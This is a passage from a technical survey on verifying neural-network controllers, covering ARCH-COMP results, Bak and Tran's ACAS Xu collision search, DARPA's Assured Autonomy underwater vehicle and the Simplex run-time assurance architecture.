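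In 2026 it was absent. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe results from four tools on the same 12 problems as the year before. They give no reason for NNV's absence, although the first three of them, including Taylor Johnson, work at Vanderbilt. The four tools were:

- CORA, which now uses polynomial zonotopes, whose points may depend on products of the weights
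- CROWN-Reach, which combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models for the plant
- JuliaReach, which uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant
- immrax, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, which uses intervals and polytopes and assumes that the controller acts continuously.

Most problems have several versions. The table counts the versions each tool settled, along with its time for cruise control.

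| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Unknown | Cruise control (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 3.2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 2.9 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

One of CORA's proofs covers a smaller set of starting states than the problem requires. One of immrax's two violations is doubtful because, in their text, Sasaki and colleagues describe the same case as verified.

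The cruise control problem is the easier test from 2019, and its controller has five layers of 20 neurons each. In 2019, NNV needed ten separate runs to verify it, which took about 51 minutes in total on a laptop. All four tools now verify it in a few seconds or less. The competition runs on a server, but better hardware alone is unlikely to explain a speedup of about 1,000 times or more.

Other problems are still hard. In one, a quadrotor with 12 state variables must climb to a given height and stay there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour, and JuliaReach succeeded only when each uncertain starting value had a range 100 times smaller. No tool proved that a spacecraft stays below its speed limit while docking, partly because the limit depends nonlinearly on the distance. Balancing a pole on a cart is difficult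 because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 times. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons.

How a controller was trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. In one problem, two controllers steer a robot around an obstacle, one with ordinary training and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one.

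### Controllers that act continuously

The verification result can also depend on how often the controller acts. In one of the ARCH problems, a network has to bring a pendulum into a given range within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the network succeeds if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. In immrax's analysis, where the same network acted continuously, the pendulum arrived too late.

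Bak's group at Stony Brook studied this question with an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. Control engineers generally expect a controller to do better if it acts more often, but ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, show that verification gets harder. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s. Its state consists of its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A network estimates both from a camera image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle:

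φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Nobody can write down the set of all images a camera might take. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore followed earlier work and used a second network that generates an image of 8 by 16 pixels from p, θ and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. Together, the two networks form one network with only four inputs. Any proof applies only to images that the second network can generate.

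Their method divides the possible states into 128 × 128 cells and computes which cells the aircraft can reach from each cell. If no sequence of such moves leads off the runway, the starting cell is safe for all time, whereas the methods above only verify safety for a few seconds. The table shows the percentage of cells from which they could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

| Controller acts | Safe cells |
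|---|---|
| once a second | 90% |
| twice a second | 89% |
| 10 times a second | 76% |
| 100 times a second | 0% |
| continuously | 84% |

The decline comes from rounding. Positions range over at least 20 metres, so each cell is at least 16 centimetres wide. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by less than a centimetre in a hundredth of a second. But if it might cross into the next cell, the analysis has to count that whole cell as reachable. At 100 commands per second, this overestimate can occur 100 times for every second of movement.

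For the continuous controller, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin. The controller and plant then form a single set of differential equations, which CORA can follow for a whole time step before any rounding. They used simulation to estimate the region the aircraft passes through, enlarged it, and then checked that the computed states stayed inside it.

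The 84% figure is not yet proven, because it assumes that the error margins are large enough. To check the margins, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN and nnenum on every cell. For about 80% of the cells, the tools timed out or crashed, in many cases after α,β-CROWN had run for 12 hours. Most of the other margins were correct, but in a few cells the true error was about 5% larger than assumed. Enlarging all the margins by 10% lowered the share of safe cells only to 83%, but the tools still could not confirm most of the margins. Each check compares the network's output with a linear function of its input, whereas verifiers usually check the output alone. The group planned to submit these checks to VNN-COMP as test problems.

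## Checking ACAS Xu as a complete control loop

The ten standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks do not show whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice for a whole encounter avoids the other aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that it does for every starting position, heading and speed, but found collisions.

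### The model

In their model, two aircraft fly at constant speeds. The aircraft that follows the networks, called the ownship, flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at 0 to 1,200. The loop repeats every second:

1. The program converts the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft into the networks' five inputs.
2. It selects the network for the previous command and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.
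3. The network chooses one of its five commands. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship flies straight on.
4. Both aircraft fly on for one second.

The networks are inactive and the ownship flies straight when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. Every encounter starts outside this range. It ends in a near mid-air collision ("collision" below) if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally when they have no vertical separation left.

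The assumptions make the networks' task easier. The sensors are perfect, the ownship immediately turns at exactly the commanded rate, and the intruder never turns. Bad measurements or slow pilots therefore cannot cause a collision in this model.

### Ten encounters analysed forwards

One way to check such a system is to follow a set of starting states forwards, as in the car studies. The Vanderbilt group did this with Bak and Tran for ten encounters in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so the system uses five of the 45 networks, and the ownship gets a new command every two seconds. Only its starting position is uncertain, while all speeds and headings are fixed.

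At first NNV could handle an uncertainty of only 100 feet in each direction, and the group moved the starting point forward to shortly before the first turn. In one encounter, with the intruder approaching from behind, NNV ran out of memory unless the group varied only one coordinate. A year later, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), NNV and nnenum both verified that all ten encounters were safe with an uncertainty of 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other.

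nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter on average and NNV took 39 hours, about 800 times as long. (The paper's conclusion speaks of four orders of magnitude, which its own figures do not support.) NNV has to divide the starting area in advance and passes a nonlinear model with nine variables to CORA. nnenum splits a set only when it needs to, and replaces the equations of motion with a linear approximation that it obtains from simulations. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that this approximation is accurate because the sets are small, but they give no bound on its error, so nnenum's results are somewhat weaker than proofs.

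The two tools also computed different advice at one step in two of the encounters. When the group simulated the approach from behind 1,000 times in both programs, the ownship's sideways position differed by 243 feet on average and by more than 1,100 feet in the worst case. Near the boundary between two commands, a tiny numerical difference can change the command and send the aircraft along another path.

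These boundaries also make forward analysis computationally demanding. A set that straddles a boundary has to be split, and if every set split in two at each step, there would be 512 sets at the tenth step. Encounters can last over a minute. Sets split less often as they shrink, but the number of starting states is enormous. At the highest speeds, the aircraft approach each other at 2,400 feet per second, so the analysis has to start from a ring 2,400 feet wide around the ownship. About 3,700 squares with sides of 500 feet fit into this ring, while four cover the collision circle. Each square in the ring needs checking for every combination of headings and speeds.

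### Backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran therefore start from the collisions. They call their method quantized state backreachability. It divides positions into squares of 500 feet, speeds into steps of 100 ft/s and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. Before each run of a network, the program rounds the state to the centre of its cell, so all states in a cell receive the same command. The search then works as follows:

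1. Take one cell of collision states and assume a last command, such as "strong right".
2. Compute the set of all states from which one second of "strong right" leads into this cell. Under a fixed command the motion is linear and reversible, so a star represents this set exactly.
3. List the grid cells that the set touches. For each cell, and for each of the five commands that might have come before, run the corresponding network on the rounded state.
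4. Keep only the parts of the set where the network really commands "strong right", splitting the set if necessary.
5. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, a path leads from a permitted start to a collision, and the rounded system is unsafe. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 with each remaining part as the new target.

If the search runs out of predecessors for every collision cell, the rounded system is safe from every permitted start.

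In one of the collisions they found, the path ends with the aircraft 254 feet apart, after a strong right turn. One second earlier the aircraft were 1,299 feet apart, and the network used after a "weak right" command does output "strong right" there. A second before that they were 2,359 feet apart, and the command was "weak right". After 61 such steps back, the distance is 61,462 feet, which is outside the networks' range.

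Rounding leaves each network with a finite number of possible inputs. This grid has about 1.5 billion, and the search only tries those that might lead to a collision. It never has to compute a network's output for a whole set of inputs, so the network can have any size and any type of layer. Distance and direction depend nonlinearly on the positions, which is a difficulty for star methods, but the search avoids it by converting only single points.

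But rounding also changes the system. Near a boundary between two commands, the rounded and original systems may issue different commands, and their paths may then diverge. Bak and Tran therefore replay every counterexample without rounding. If the original system avoids the collision, they halve one of the grid spacings and search again. They prove that this process eventually either finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded system safe, though the original may still be unsafe in the second case.

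### The collisions

The full search had 1,267,200 cases to check and ran on a server with 128 virtual processor cores. It usually found a collision within a minute, and the original system collided too. The table shows the four encounters that Bak and Tran describe in detail, including two from later searches over restricted speeds.

| Encounter | Ownship (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | Duration (s) | Final distance (ft) |
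|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the edge of the range | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | 309 |
| Turn into the intruder's path | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | 254 |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | 498.5 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | about 160 | 471 |

In the encounter at the edge of the range, the network commands a weak right turn as soon as the intruder is close enough, and the aircraft still collide. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can begin earlier. However, their starting values imply that the network had enough time but commanded too gentle a turn, since a strong right turn, begun at the same moment and held, would have kept the ownship about 2,600 feet from the intruder's path.

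The turn into the intruder's path is more worrying. The intruder approaches from behind, but the ownship has already crossed its path and is moving away from it. If the ownship had flown straight, the two would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. The network turns it back and causes the collision. One of the ten Vanderbilt encounters was also an approach from behind. Both tools found it safe, but the ownship flew at 463 ft/s and the intruder at 900 ft/s in that encounter.

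The fast ownship is barely inside the 500-foot limit. This is the only one of the four encounters where the aircraft start at different altitudes.

In the case with the slow intruder, the problem begins when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. Its direction from the ownship changes by little more than one degree, but the network's input jumps from −179.3 to +179.4 degrees, and the command switches from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think this jump probably causes the collision. This case also has the most ordinary speeds of the four, about 76 and 266 miles per hour. The intruders in the other three fly at 750 miles per hour or more.

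Random simulation finds some collisions but misses the more unusual ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. The slowest intruder in those collisions flew at 928 ft/s, compared with 390 ft/s in their own search. In another 150 million simulations with different altitudes, they found only about seven collisions, none with an ownship faster than 343 ft/s.

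An intruder that turns is more dangerous. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023), about 8 in a million random encounters at the same altitude ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with 411 to 599 in a million when it turned steadily.

### What they could prove

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship speed to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They refined the grid to 250 feet and 50 ft/s and proved the rounded system safe for all intruder speeds, headings and altitude cases. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Few unmanned aircraft would benefit, since 1,000 ft/s is about 680 miles per hour. In the collision with the fast ownship, the ownship's speed was just below this range, between 950 and 1,000 ft/s.

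They also proved the rounded system safe for an ownship at exactly 200 ft/s and an intruder at 185 ft/s, whether the aircraft were at the same altitude or different ones. They chose these speeds to compare their result with *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), a forward analysis of a simpler system with smaller networks. The forward analysis took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's took 61 seconds on 128 virtual cores, or at most about two hours of processor time. However, the forward method covers the networks without rounding and can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and delays.

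Bak and Tran's proofs have another gap, because the model checks for collisions only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 ft/s, two aircraft can cross the whole collision circle in half a second. The gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because the starting distance varies continuously. If a collision falls between two checks, a slightly different starting distance will often produce a collision at a check.

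An engineer could make the proofs apply by building the rounding into the aircraft's software. The system would then behave like a large lookup table, except that a network computes each entry when needed. Bak and Tran think this could help with certification and would usually reduce performance only slightly. The approach only works for networks with few inputs, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Sheikhi and Bak considered full verification of the original system, without rounding, to be beyond the tools of 2023.

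### The real ACAS Xu

Bak and Tran's result does not show that the real ACAS Xu is unsafe. They tested the public networks, which imitate an early version of the system's table, rather than the table itself. The collisions could come from the table or from errors introduced by compressing it into networks.

The finished system also works differently. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020) set out the US standard. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the ACAS X family chooses its advice from numeric tables, and compressing them with neural networks is a subject of research. The system averages the table's values over several possible situations instead of relying on a single estimate. It can coordinate with the other aircraft, and the version for unmanned aircraft can also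 advise climbing or descending. Any of these differences might prevent the four collisions, but nobody can tell without testing the real system.

Developers also judge collision avoidance differently, by simulating large numbers of realistic encounters and comparing how many end in a collision with and without the system. No system can prevent every collision, because a faster intruder that turns towards the ownship will always catch it. But as Bak and Tran point out, a system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the encounter where the network turns the ownship back.

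### Why the standard properties miss these collisions

The 180 standard test cases cover only ownship speeds of 980 ft/s or more. The ownship is slower in all four encounters, so these properties never apply, and a network could satisfy them all and still cause every one of these collisions.

Adding more properties of the same kind would not necessarily help. In the encounter where the network turns the ownship back, its first command is a weak right turn while the intruder is still ten miles behind. This command would be harmless if the ownship straightened out soon afterwards. The collision results from about fifty seconds of right turns, which a property of a single output cannot describe.

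A property of the network can still guarantee the safety of the system if the property is derived from the motion of the aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does this for networks that advise climbing or descending, using an earlier proof of which commands are safe in which situations. The verifier then only has to check that the network always chooses a safe command, and where it does, the proof holds for an unlimited time. The check also found unsafe advice. In one case, the network advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then a descent at the same rate.

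## The underwater vehicle of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

The car and aircraft studies placed learned controllers in fairly simple models. A working vehicle usually has several learned parts, along with sensors and conventional software. In 2018 the Vanderbilt group began work on one such vehicle, an unmanned submersible that inspects pipelines, with money from DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research.

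### What DARPA asked for

Engineers have traditionally shown that a system is safe by following strict standards during development and then testing it. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, this approach assumes that the system stops learning once it is in use. The Assured Autonomy programme aimed instead for "continual assurance", in which developers would make a provisional case for safety at the design stage and the system would check and update that case while it operated. DARPA also wanted the resulting tools to be publicly available.

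The call for proposals listed four areas of work: design, monitoring during operation, "dynamic assurance" to connect the two, and test vehicles. The programme was to have three phases totalling four years, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft* (2017) reported. Vanderbilt won a $7.2 million contract in April 2018. The contract later grew to $9.9 million and ran until August 2024, according to HigherGov's contract record, *FA875018C0089*. Gabor Karsai led the project, and Taylor Johnson's group handled verification.

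DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations from the first phase:

- Air: Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies on an aircraft that taxies by itself. In a live test, it steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera.
- Land: HRL Laboratories and the US Army tested an off-road vehicle that uses a laser scanner to tell the ground from obstacles.
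- Underwater: Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that inspects structures on the seabed without a map.

DARPA reports that the learned components greatly reduced the time and energy the underwater mission needed, but it gives no figures and does not say whether the vehicle ran at sea or in a simulator. Sandeep Neema, the programme's manager, said important work remained before anyone could deploy these technologies.

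### The vehicle and its model

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, used NNV's star methods to check whether the vehicle avoids a stationary obstacle in its path. They started from a simulated vehicle, whose control loop works as follows:

1. Sonar measures the distance to the obstacle and how close the vehicle will come to it on its present course.
2. A neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons turns these two numbers into four outputs.
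3. A nonlinear function converts the four outputs into a change of heading and a speed.
4. A conventional controller sets the propeller and fins accordingly.

The network was trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward discouraged it from getting close to an obstacle and from changing course when the path was clear.

This loop was too complicated for reachability analysis, so Manzanas Lopez and colleagues replaced everything except the controller network. They replaced the sonar with a second network, with seven hidden layers of ten neurons, that computes the two measurements from the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle. A third network, with 50 neurons in three layers, replaced the nonlinear function in step 3.

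A linear model replaced the vehicle and its conventional controller:

x′ = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx.

Here u contains the commanded heading change and speed, and y contains the vehicle's position and heading. The state x consists of eight numbers with no direct physical meaning. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues obtained the matrices by system identification. They put the simulated vehicle through various manoeuvres, recorded its movements at regular intervals and fitted the matrices to these recordings. Two spatial dimensions were enough because the vehicle keeps a constant depth.

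### Four encounters with an obstacle

The obstacle is a box with sides of one metre. The vehicle satisfies the safety property if it always stays more than two metres from the centre of the box.

NNV analysed the closed-loop system, including all three networks, in steps of one second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the reachable sets "exact" in their summary, but they are over-approximations because NNV puts a box around the states after each step. The published algorithm also appears to pair every possible state with every possible command, which loses the link between state and command that made the braking analysis so accurate.

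The table shows the four encounters they analysed. The third column, calculated from the published positions and headings, shows how far from the obstacle's centre the vehicle would pass if it never turned.

| Encounter | Distance at the start (m) | Closest approach without turning (m) | Seconds analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor correction | 24 | 8.2 | 24 | safe |
| Immediate correction | 49 | 0.4 | 30 | safe |
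| Close start | 17 | 3.6 | 11 | inconclusive |
| New path | 31 | 3.7 | 29 | safe |

The second encounter is the only one in which the vehicle has to turn to satisfy the property, so the study contains just one proof that the controller avoids a collision that would otherwise happen. The proofs for the first and fourth encounters still have some value, because they show that the controller does not steer a safe vehicle into the obstacle.

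In the encounter with the close start, the computed set touched the forbidden circle after 11 seconds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues label this encounter "unsafe" but acknowledge that the over-approximation makes the result inconclusive. Since a straight course would have cleared the circle, the contact may be due to the width of the computed sets rather than the vehicle's behaviour.

In the fourth encounter, the vehicle stays at least 12 metres from the obstacle, much further than necessary. The researchers note that such a large detour may be undesirable and attribute it to what the controller learned from the reward.

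The proofs cover a range of starting states, in which each of the eight numbers can vary by 0.0001 in either direction. In the encounter with the close start, this lets the starting position vary by more than four metres in either direction along one map axis, if the model computes position by the formula y = Cx alone. The entries of C must then be large, because they convert state values no larger than about 0.044 in size into a coordinate of −1,933 metres.

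### How far the proof reaches

To check the linear model, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gave it the same commands as the simulated vehicle in a separate run. The two positions differed by about 0.6 metres on average. The researchers consider this small for a vehicle two metres long that travels at 1.5 metres per second.

The model's error is large compared with the safety margin, though. The corners of the box are 0.7 metres from its centre, and the ends of the vehicle are one metre from its middle. If the model's position refers to the middle, a vehicle two metres from the centre of the box could be less than 0.3 metres from hitting it. The analysis does not allow for this error, so a proof that only just meets the two-metre limit would not rule out a collision even in the simulator. The fourth encounter leaves plenty of room for such errors.

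Checking the position only once a second matters less. If a vehicle travels straight at 1.5 metres per second and is outside the circle at two successive checks, it can go at most about 15 centimetres into the circle between them.

As further evidence, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the vehicle's "actual trajectory" stayed inside the computed sets in each encounter. This trajectory also came from the simulator. The study includes no test in water, so, like the braking study, it does not show that the model matches a real vehicle.

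The proof's biggest omission is perception. The network that replaced the sonar receives the exact positions of the vehicle and the obstacle, so the proof does not cover sonar noise, false echoes or missed obstacles. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes a similar analysis of Northrop Grumman's vehicle over a single step. That analysis covered the control network and a model of the vehicle, but not the perception network that interprets the sonar images.

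### Learning to follow a pipe

Another version of the vehicle used a camera to follow a pipeline. *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Vanderbilt team built it. They first wrote a conventional program that steered along the pipe using its true position, which only the simulator could provide. They then trained a network to imitate this program from camera images alone.

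The training data came from 24 simulated runs over a flat, empty seabed. The team used six pipes with different bends and a mirror image of each. The vehicle followed each of the 12 pipes once along the ideal path and once with random deviations, so that the data would also include views of the pipe from slightly off course.

As in the taxiway study, nobody can define the set of possible camera images, which complicates verifying this network. The training data also leave out much of what a real seabed contains, such as rocks, plants and murky water. The Vanderbilt team therefore added a monitor that estimates during operation whether an image resembles the training data.

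### Monitors for unfamiliar images

One of these monitors uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has learned to do this on the training images, it usually reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Karsai and colleagues turn the errors into an alarm in four steps:

1. Before operation, they measure the reconstruction error on a separate set of familiar images.
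2. For each new image, the monitor produces several slightly different reconstructions and measures the error of each.
3. For each error, it computes a p-value, the fraction of the familiar images with an error at least as large. A p-value of 0.01 means that only one familiar image in a hundred was as hard to reconstruct.
4. It combines the p-values into a score and raises an alarm if the score stays high over successive images.

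In its simplest form, the score is a product with one factor for each p-value p,

ε pᵉ⁻¹, where e = ε is a number between 0 and 1.

For ε = ½ the factor is 1/(2√p), which is 5 for p = 0.01 but only 0.625 for p = 0.64. Five p-values of 0.01 in a row therefore give a score of 3,125, while five of 0.64 give about 0.1. The monitor averages the product over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one.

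Karsai and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated car with emergency braking. They trained its perception network in dry weather or light rain (0 to 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale), and the monitor detected heavier rain. They report few false alarms and short delays. Their example of an unfamiliar situation for the underwater vehicle is a pipe that disappears from view.

The monitor can raise an alarm even when the network is right. In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, Karsai points out that an unusual image may be a rare example of the kind the network trained on. The network can also misread an image that looks familiar. The monitor therefore cannot replace the missing proof for perception, but it can warn that the vehicle is operating outside the conditions its developers tested.

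### Assurance cases and the toolchain

The team combined proofs, tests and monitors in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe. It has the form of a tree, with a general claim at the top and more specific claims below it. The claims at the bottom rest directly on evidence. For an underwater vehicle, "the vehicle avoids obstacles" might depend on two claims:

- The controller steers clear whenever it receives correct distances. A reachability proof could support this.
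- The distances are correct, or a monitor raises an alarm in time. This needs tests of the sonar, the perception network and the monitor.

Writing the argument down makes it obvious that the proof supports only the first claim. It also shows which evidence developers have to renew if they retrain a network.

Vanderbilt's software for this work, the ALC toolchain, includes NNV. Engineers use the toolchain to design a system, generate training data in a simulator, train the networks and build the assurance case. It records which data and settings produced each network, so an engineer can repeat any step or trace a faulty network back to its data. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *ALC Toolchain* also lists functions for use during operation, including updated risk estimates and reachability analysis that is fast enough to run on the vehicle and can trigger a switch to a backup controller.

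According to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, one of the project's goals was to verify networks as large as VGG16, the photograph classifier from the ImageStar experiments, within an hour. Karsai and colleagues report one such check that took less than ten minutes, again for very small changes to the image.

### Use outside the project

DARPA's public portal offers both NNV and the toolchain, which comes with a demonstration based on the BlueROV2, a small commercial underwater vehicle. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS* describes this demonstration as a software package that builds on existing simulators. The vehicle's maker, Blue Robotics, publicised a later study in which a network detects faults and the vehicle changes its plan in response, but that vehicle was simulated too. The project also built a small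 mobile robot that moves similarly to an underwater vehicle and carries sonar and laser sensors.

DARPA and Vanderbilt do not name anyone outside the programme who uses the obstacle-avoidance controller or its proof. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a short notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), describes the programme's goals but reports no use of the tools. The programme's clearest lasting product is NNV, which gained its closed-loop and image methods during these years.

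### DARPA's next programme

DARPA assessed the programme's results in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), which announced a successor. It credited Assured Autonomy with tools for verification, monitoring and assurance cases, and with faster detection of faults in learned components. But developers could still repair a faulty network only by retraining it, which might not remove the fault. Backup systems kept vehicles safe, but a vehicle could not complete its mission if unreliable networks triggered its backups too often.

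ANSR therefore asked for a different kind of learning system, which would combine neural networks with explicit rules, maps or equations of motion. Its verification teams had to translate these hybrid systems into a form they could analyse, identify the situations in which the system provably meets its requirements, and estimate the risk in all others. Separate teams would attack the systems and test the safety claims. DARPA wanted performance to fall by less than 5% when these teams changed a scene, for example by altering how people or vehicles move.

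The intended application was also more demanding than pipeline inspection. An autonomous system would explore a crowded city, distinguish hostile from friendly and neutral people, and report what it found. It would carry a payload for "effects", a military term that includes weapons, and a human would control their use. The plan covered four years from January 2023, starting with simulations and ending with live exercises.

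Neema conceived both programmes. According to DARPA's page *Dr. Sandeep Neema*, he worked at the agency until September 2022 and was also a professor at Vanderbilt from August 2020. The university had won its Assured Autonomy contract more than two years before his professorship began.

In their 2026 paper on NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge a DARPA contract whose number dates it to 2023, the year ANSR was due to begin, but they do not name the programme. They also thank the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. The Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, administered the 2018 contract for DARPA, and the 2023 contract number has the same prefix, so both contracts can look like Air Force funding. The Air Force did fund some of the earlier work directly. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge a grant from its Office of Scientific Research in the underwater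 study, but Tumlin and colleagues list no Air Force grant for NNV3.

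## The Simplex architecture and reachability computed in real time

Vanderbilt's toolchain for the underwater vehicle can switch to a backup controller during operation. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a general design for this kind of switching, now known as the Simplex architecture. An early publication is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). In 1998 Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented the architecture as a safe way to upgrade control software while the system keeps running.

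Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. For example, a fast sorting program that nobody has verified can be paired with a slow, verified one. The system checks each result of the fast program, which is easy, and runs the slow program if the result is wrong. The combination always sorts correctly and is usually fast.

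In a control system, Simplex has three parts:

- The untrusted controller performs well, but nobody has verified it. It can be any program, including a neural network.
- The safety controller is simple and verified, and usually performs less well.
- The decision module chooses, in every control period, which of the two controls the plant.

Engineers call this kind of supervision run-time assurance. The main controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds before an automatic system took over and pulled it up.

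### The safety argument

A moving vehicle cannot undo a bad command, so the decision module has to intervene before the vehicle violates a safety limit. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes two sets of states. A state is admissible if it violates no safety limit. It is recoverable if the safety controller, taking over immediately, would keep the system admissible from then on. A car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s is in an admissible state, but not a recoverable one, because it cannot brake in time.

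The decision module allows an untrusted command only if the system will stay admissible for the whole period and end it in a recoverable state. The proof of safety is an induction over control periods:

1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. Suppose it is in a recoverable state at the start of some period. If the module allows the untrusted command, the system stays admissible and ends the period in a recoverable state, because the module has checked this. If the module refuses, the safety controller takes over and, by the definition of "recoverable", achieves the same.
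3. The next period therefore also starts in a recoverable state, and step 2 applies again.

The argument assumes nothing about the untrusted controller. Safety depends only on the safety controller and the decision module, including the model and measurements they use.

Take a car that approaches a wall at 10 m/s and is 12 metres away. The untrusted controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one period of 0.1 seconds, and the safety controller brakes at 5 m/s². During the period the car would travel

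10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres

and reach 10.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 metres. The total is 11.41 metres, so the module allows the command.

One period later the car is 10.99 metres from the wall. Accelerating again would bring the total to 11.85 metres, so the module switches. The car brakes and stops 0.59 metres from the wall.

If the car were 11 metres away at 10 m/s, the module would have to reject the first acceleration too. Braking at once takes 10 metres, so the car would still stop in time. But if the untrusted controller commanded gentle braking, at 1 m/s², the car would need 10.80 metres, and the module could allow it. Knowing the actual command therefore helps the module avoid unnecessary switches.

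### The ellipsoid rule

For a car and a wall, a short formula identifies the recoverable states. Most systems have no such formula, and the older method uses an ellipsoid instead. Engineers approximate the plant by linear equations, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and use a safety controller of the form u = Kx. An optimisation program then finds a matrix P for which the quantity

V(x) = xᵀPx

falls steadily whenever the safety controller is in charge. V is a Lyapunov function. It behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, which is positive everywhere except at rest and keeps decreasing. A system that starts with V below 1 therefore stays below 1.

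The states with V < 1 form an ellipsoid. The program makes it as large as possible while keeping it within the safety limits, so every state inside is recoverable. During operation, the module only has to compute V. Engineers have used this method for systems as complicated as the automatic landing of an F-16.

The module has to switch before the state reaches the edge, because the untrusted controller could push the state across it within one period. The safety margin must be at least as wide as the greatest distance the system can move in one period under any command. The module should also wait until the state is back inside the margin before it returns control, since switching back and forth arbitrarily can make a system unstable.

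A system with one variable shows how cautious this rule is. Suppose

dx/dt = x + u, with u between −1 and 1.

Without control, x moves away from zero ever faster. The safety controller u = −2x gives dx/dt = −x, which brings x back to zero. The controller can only use this formula while x is between −0.5 and 0.5, because beyond that u would be outside the permitted range. The "ellipsoid" is therefore this interval, with V = 4x².

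Outside the interval, the safety controller can still apply its full control input. At x = 0.8 it sets u = −1, so dx/dt = −0.2 and x returns to zero. The controller can recover from every state between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as the ellipsoid.

The margin reduces the allowed range further. Inside the interval, x can change by up to 1.5 per second, so with a period of 0.1 seconds the margin is 0.15 and the module switches at 0.35. An exact calculation shows that even the worst command would be harmless up to about 0.81.

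An ellipsoid's fixed shape also becomes a problem as the number of variables grows. In *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) compare the volume of a ball with that of the box around it. The ball fills 79% of the box in two dimensions, 31% in four and 0.25% in ten. An ellipsoid can similarly miss a large part of a recoverable set, though recoverable sets are not generally boxes.

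### The reachability rule

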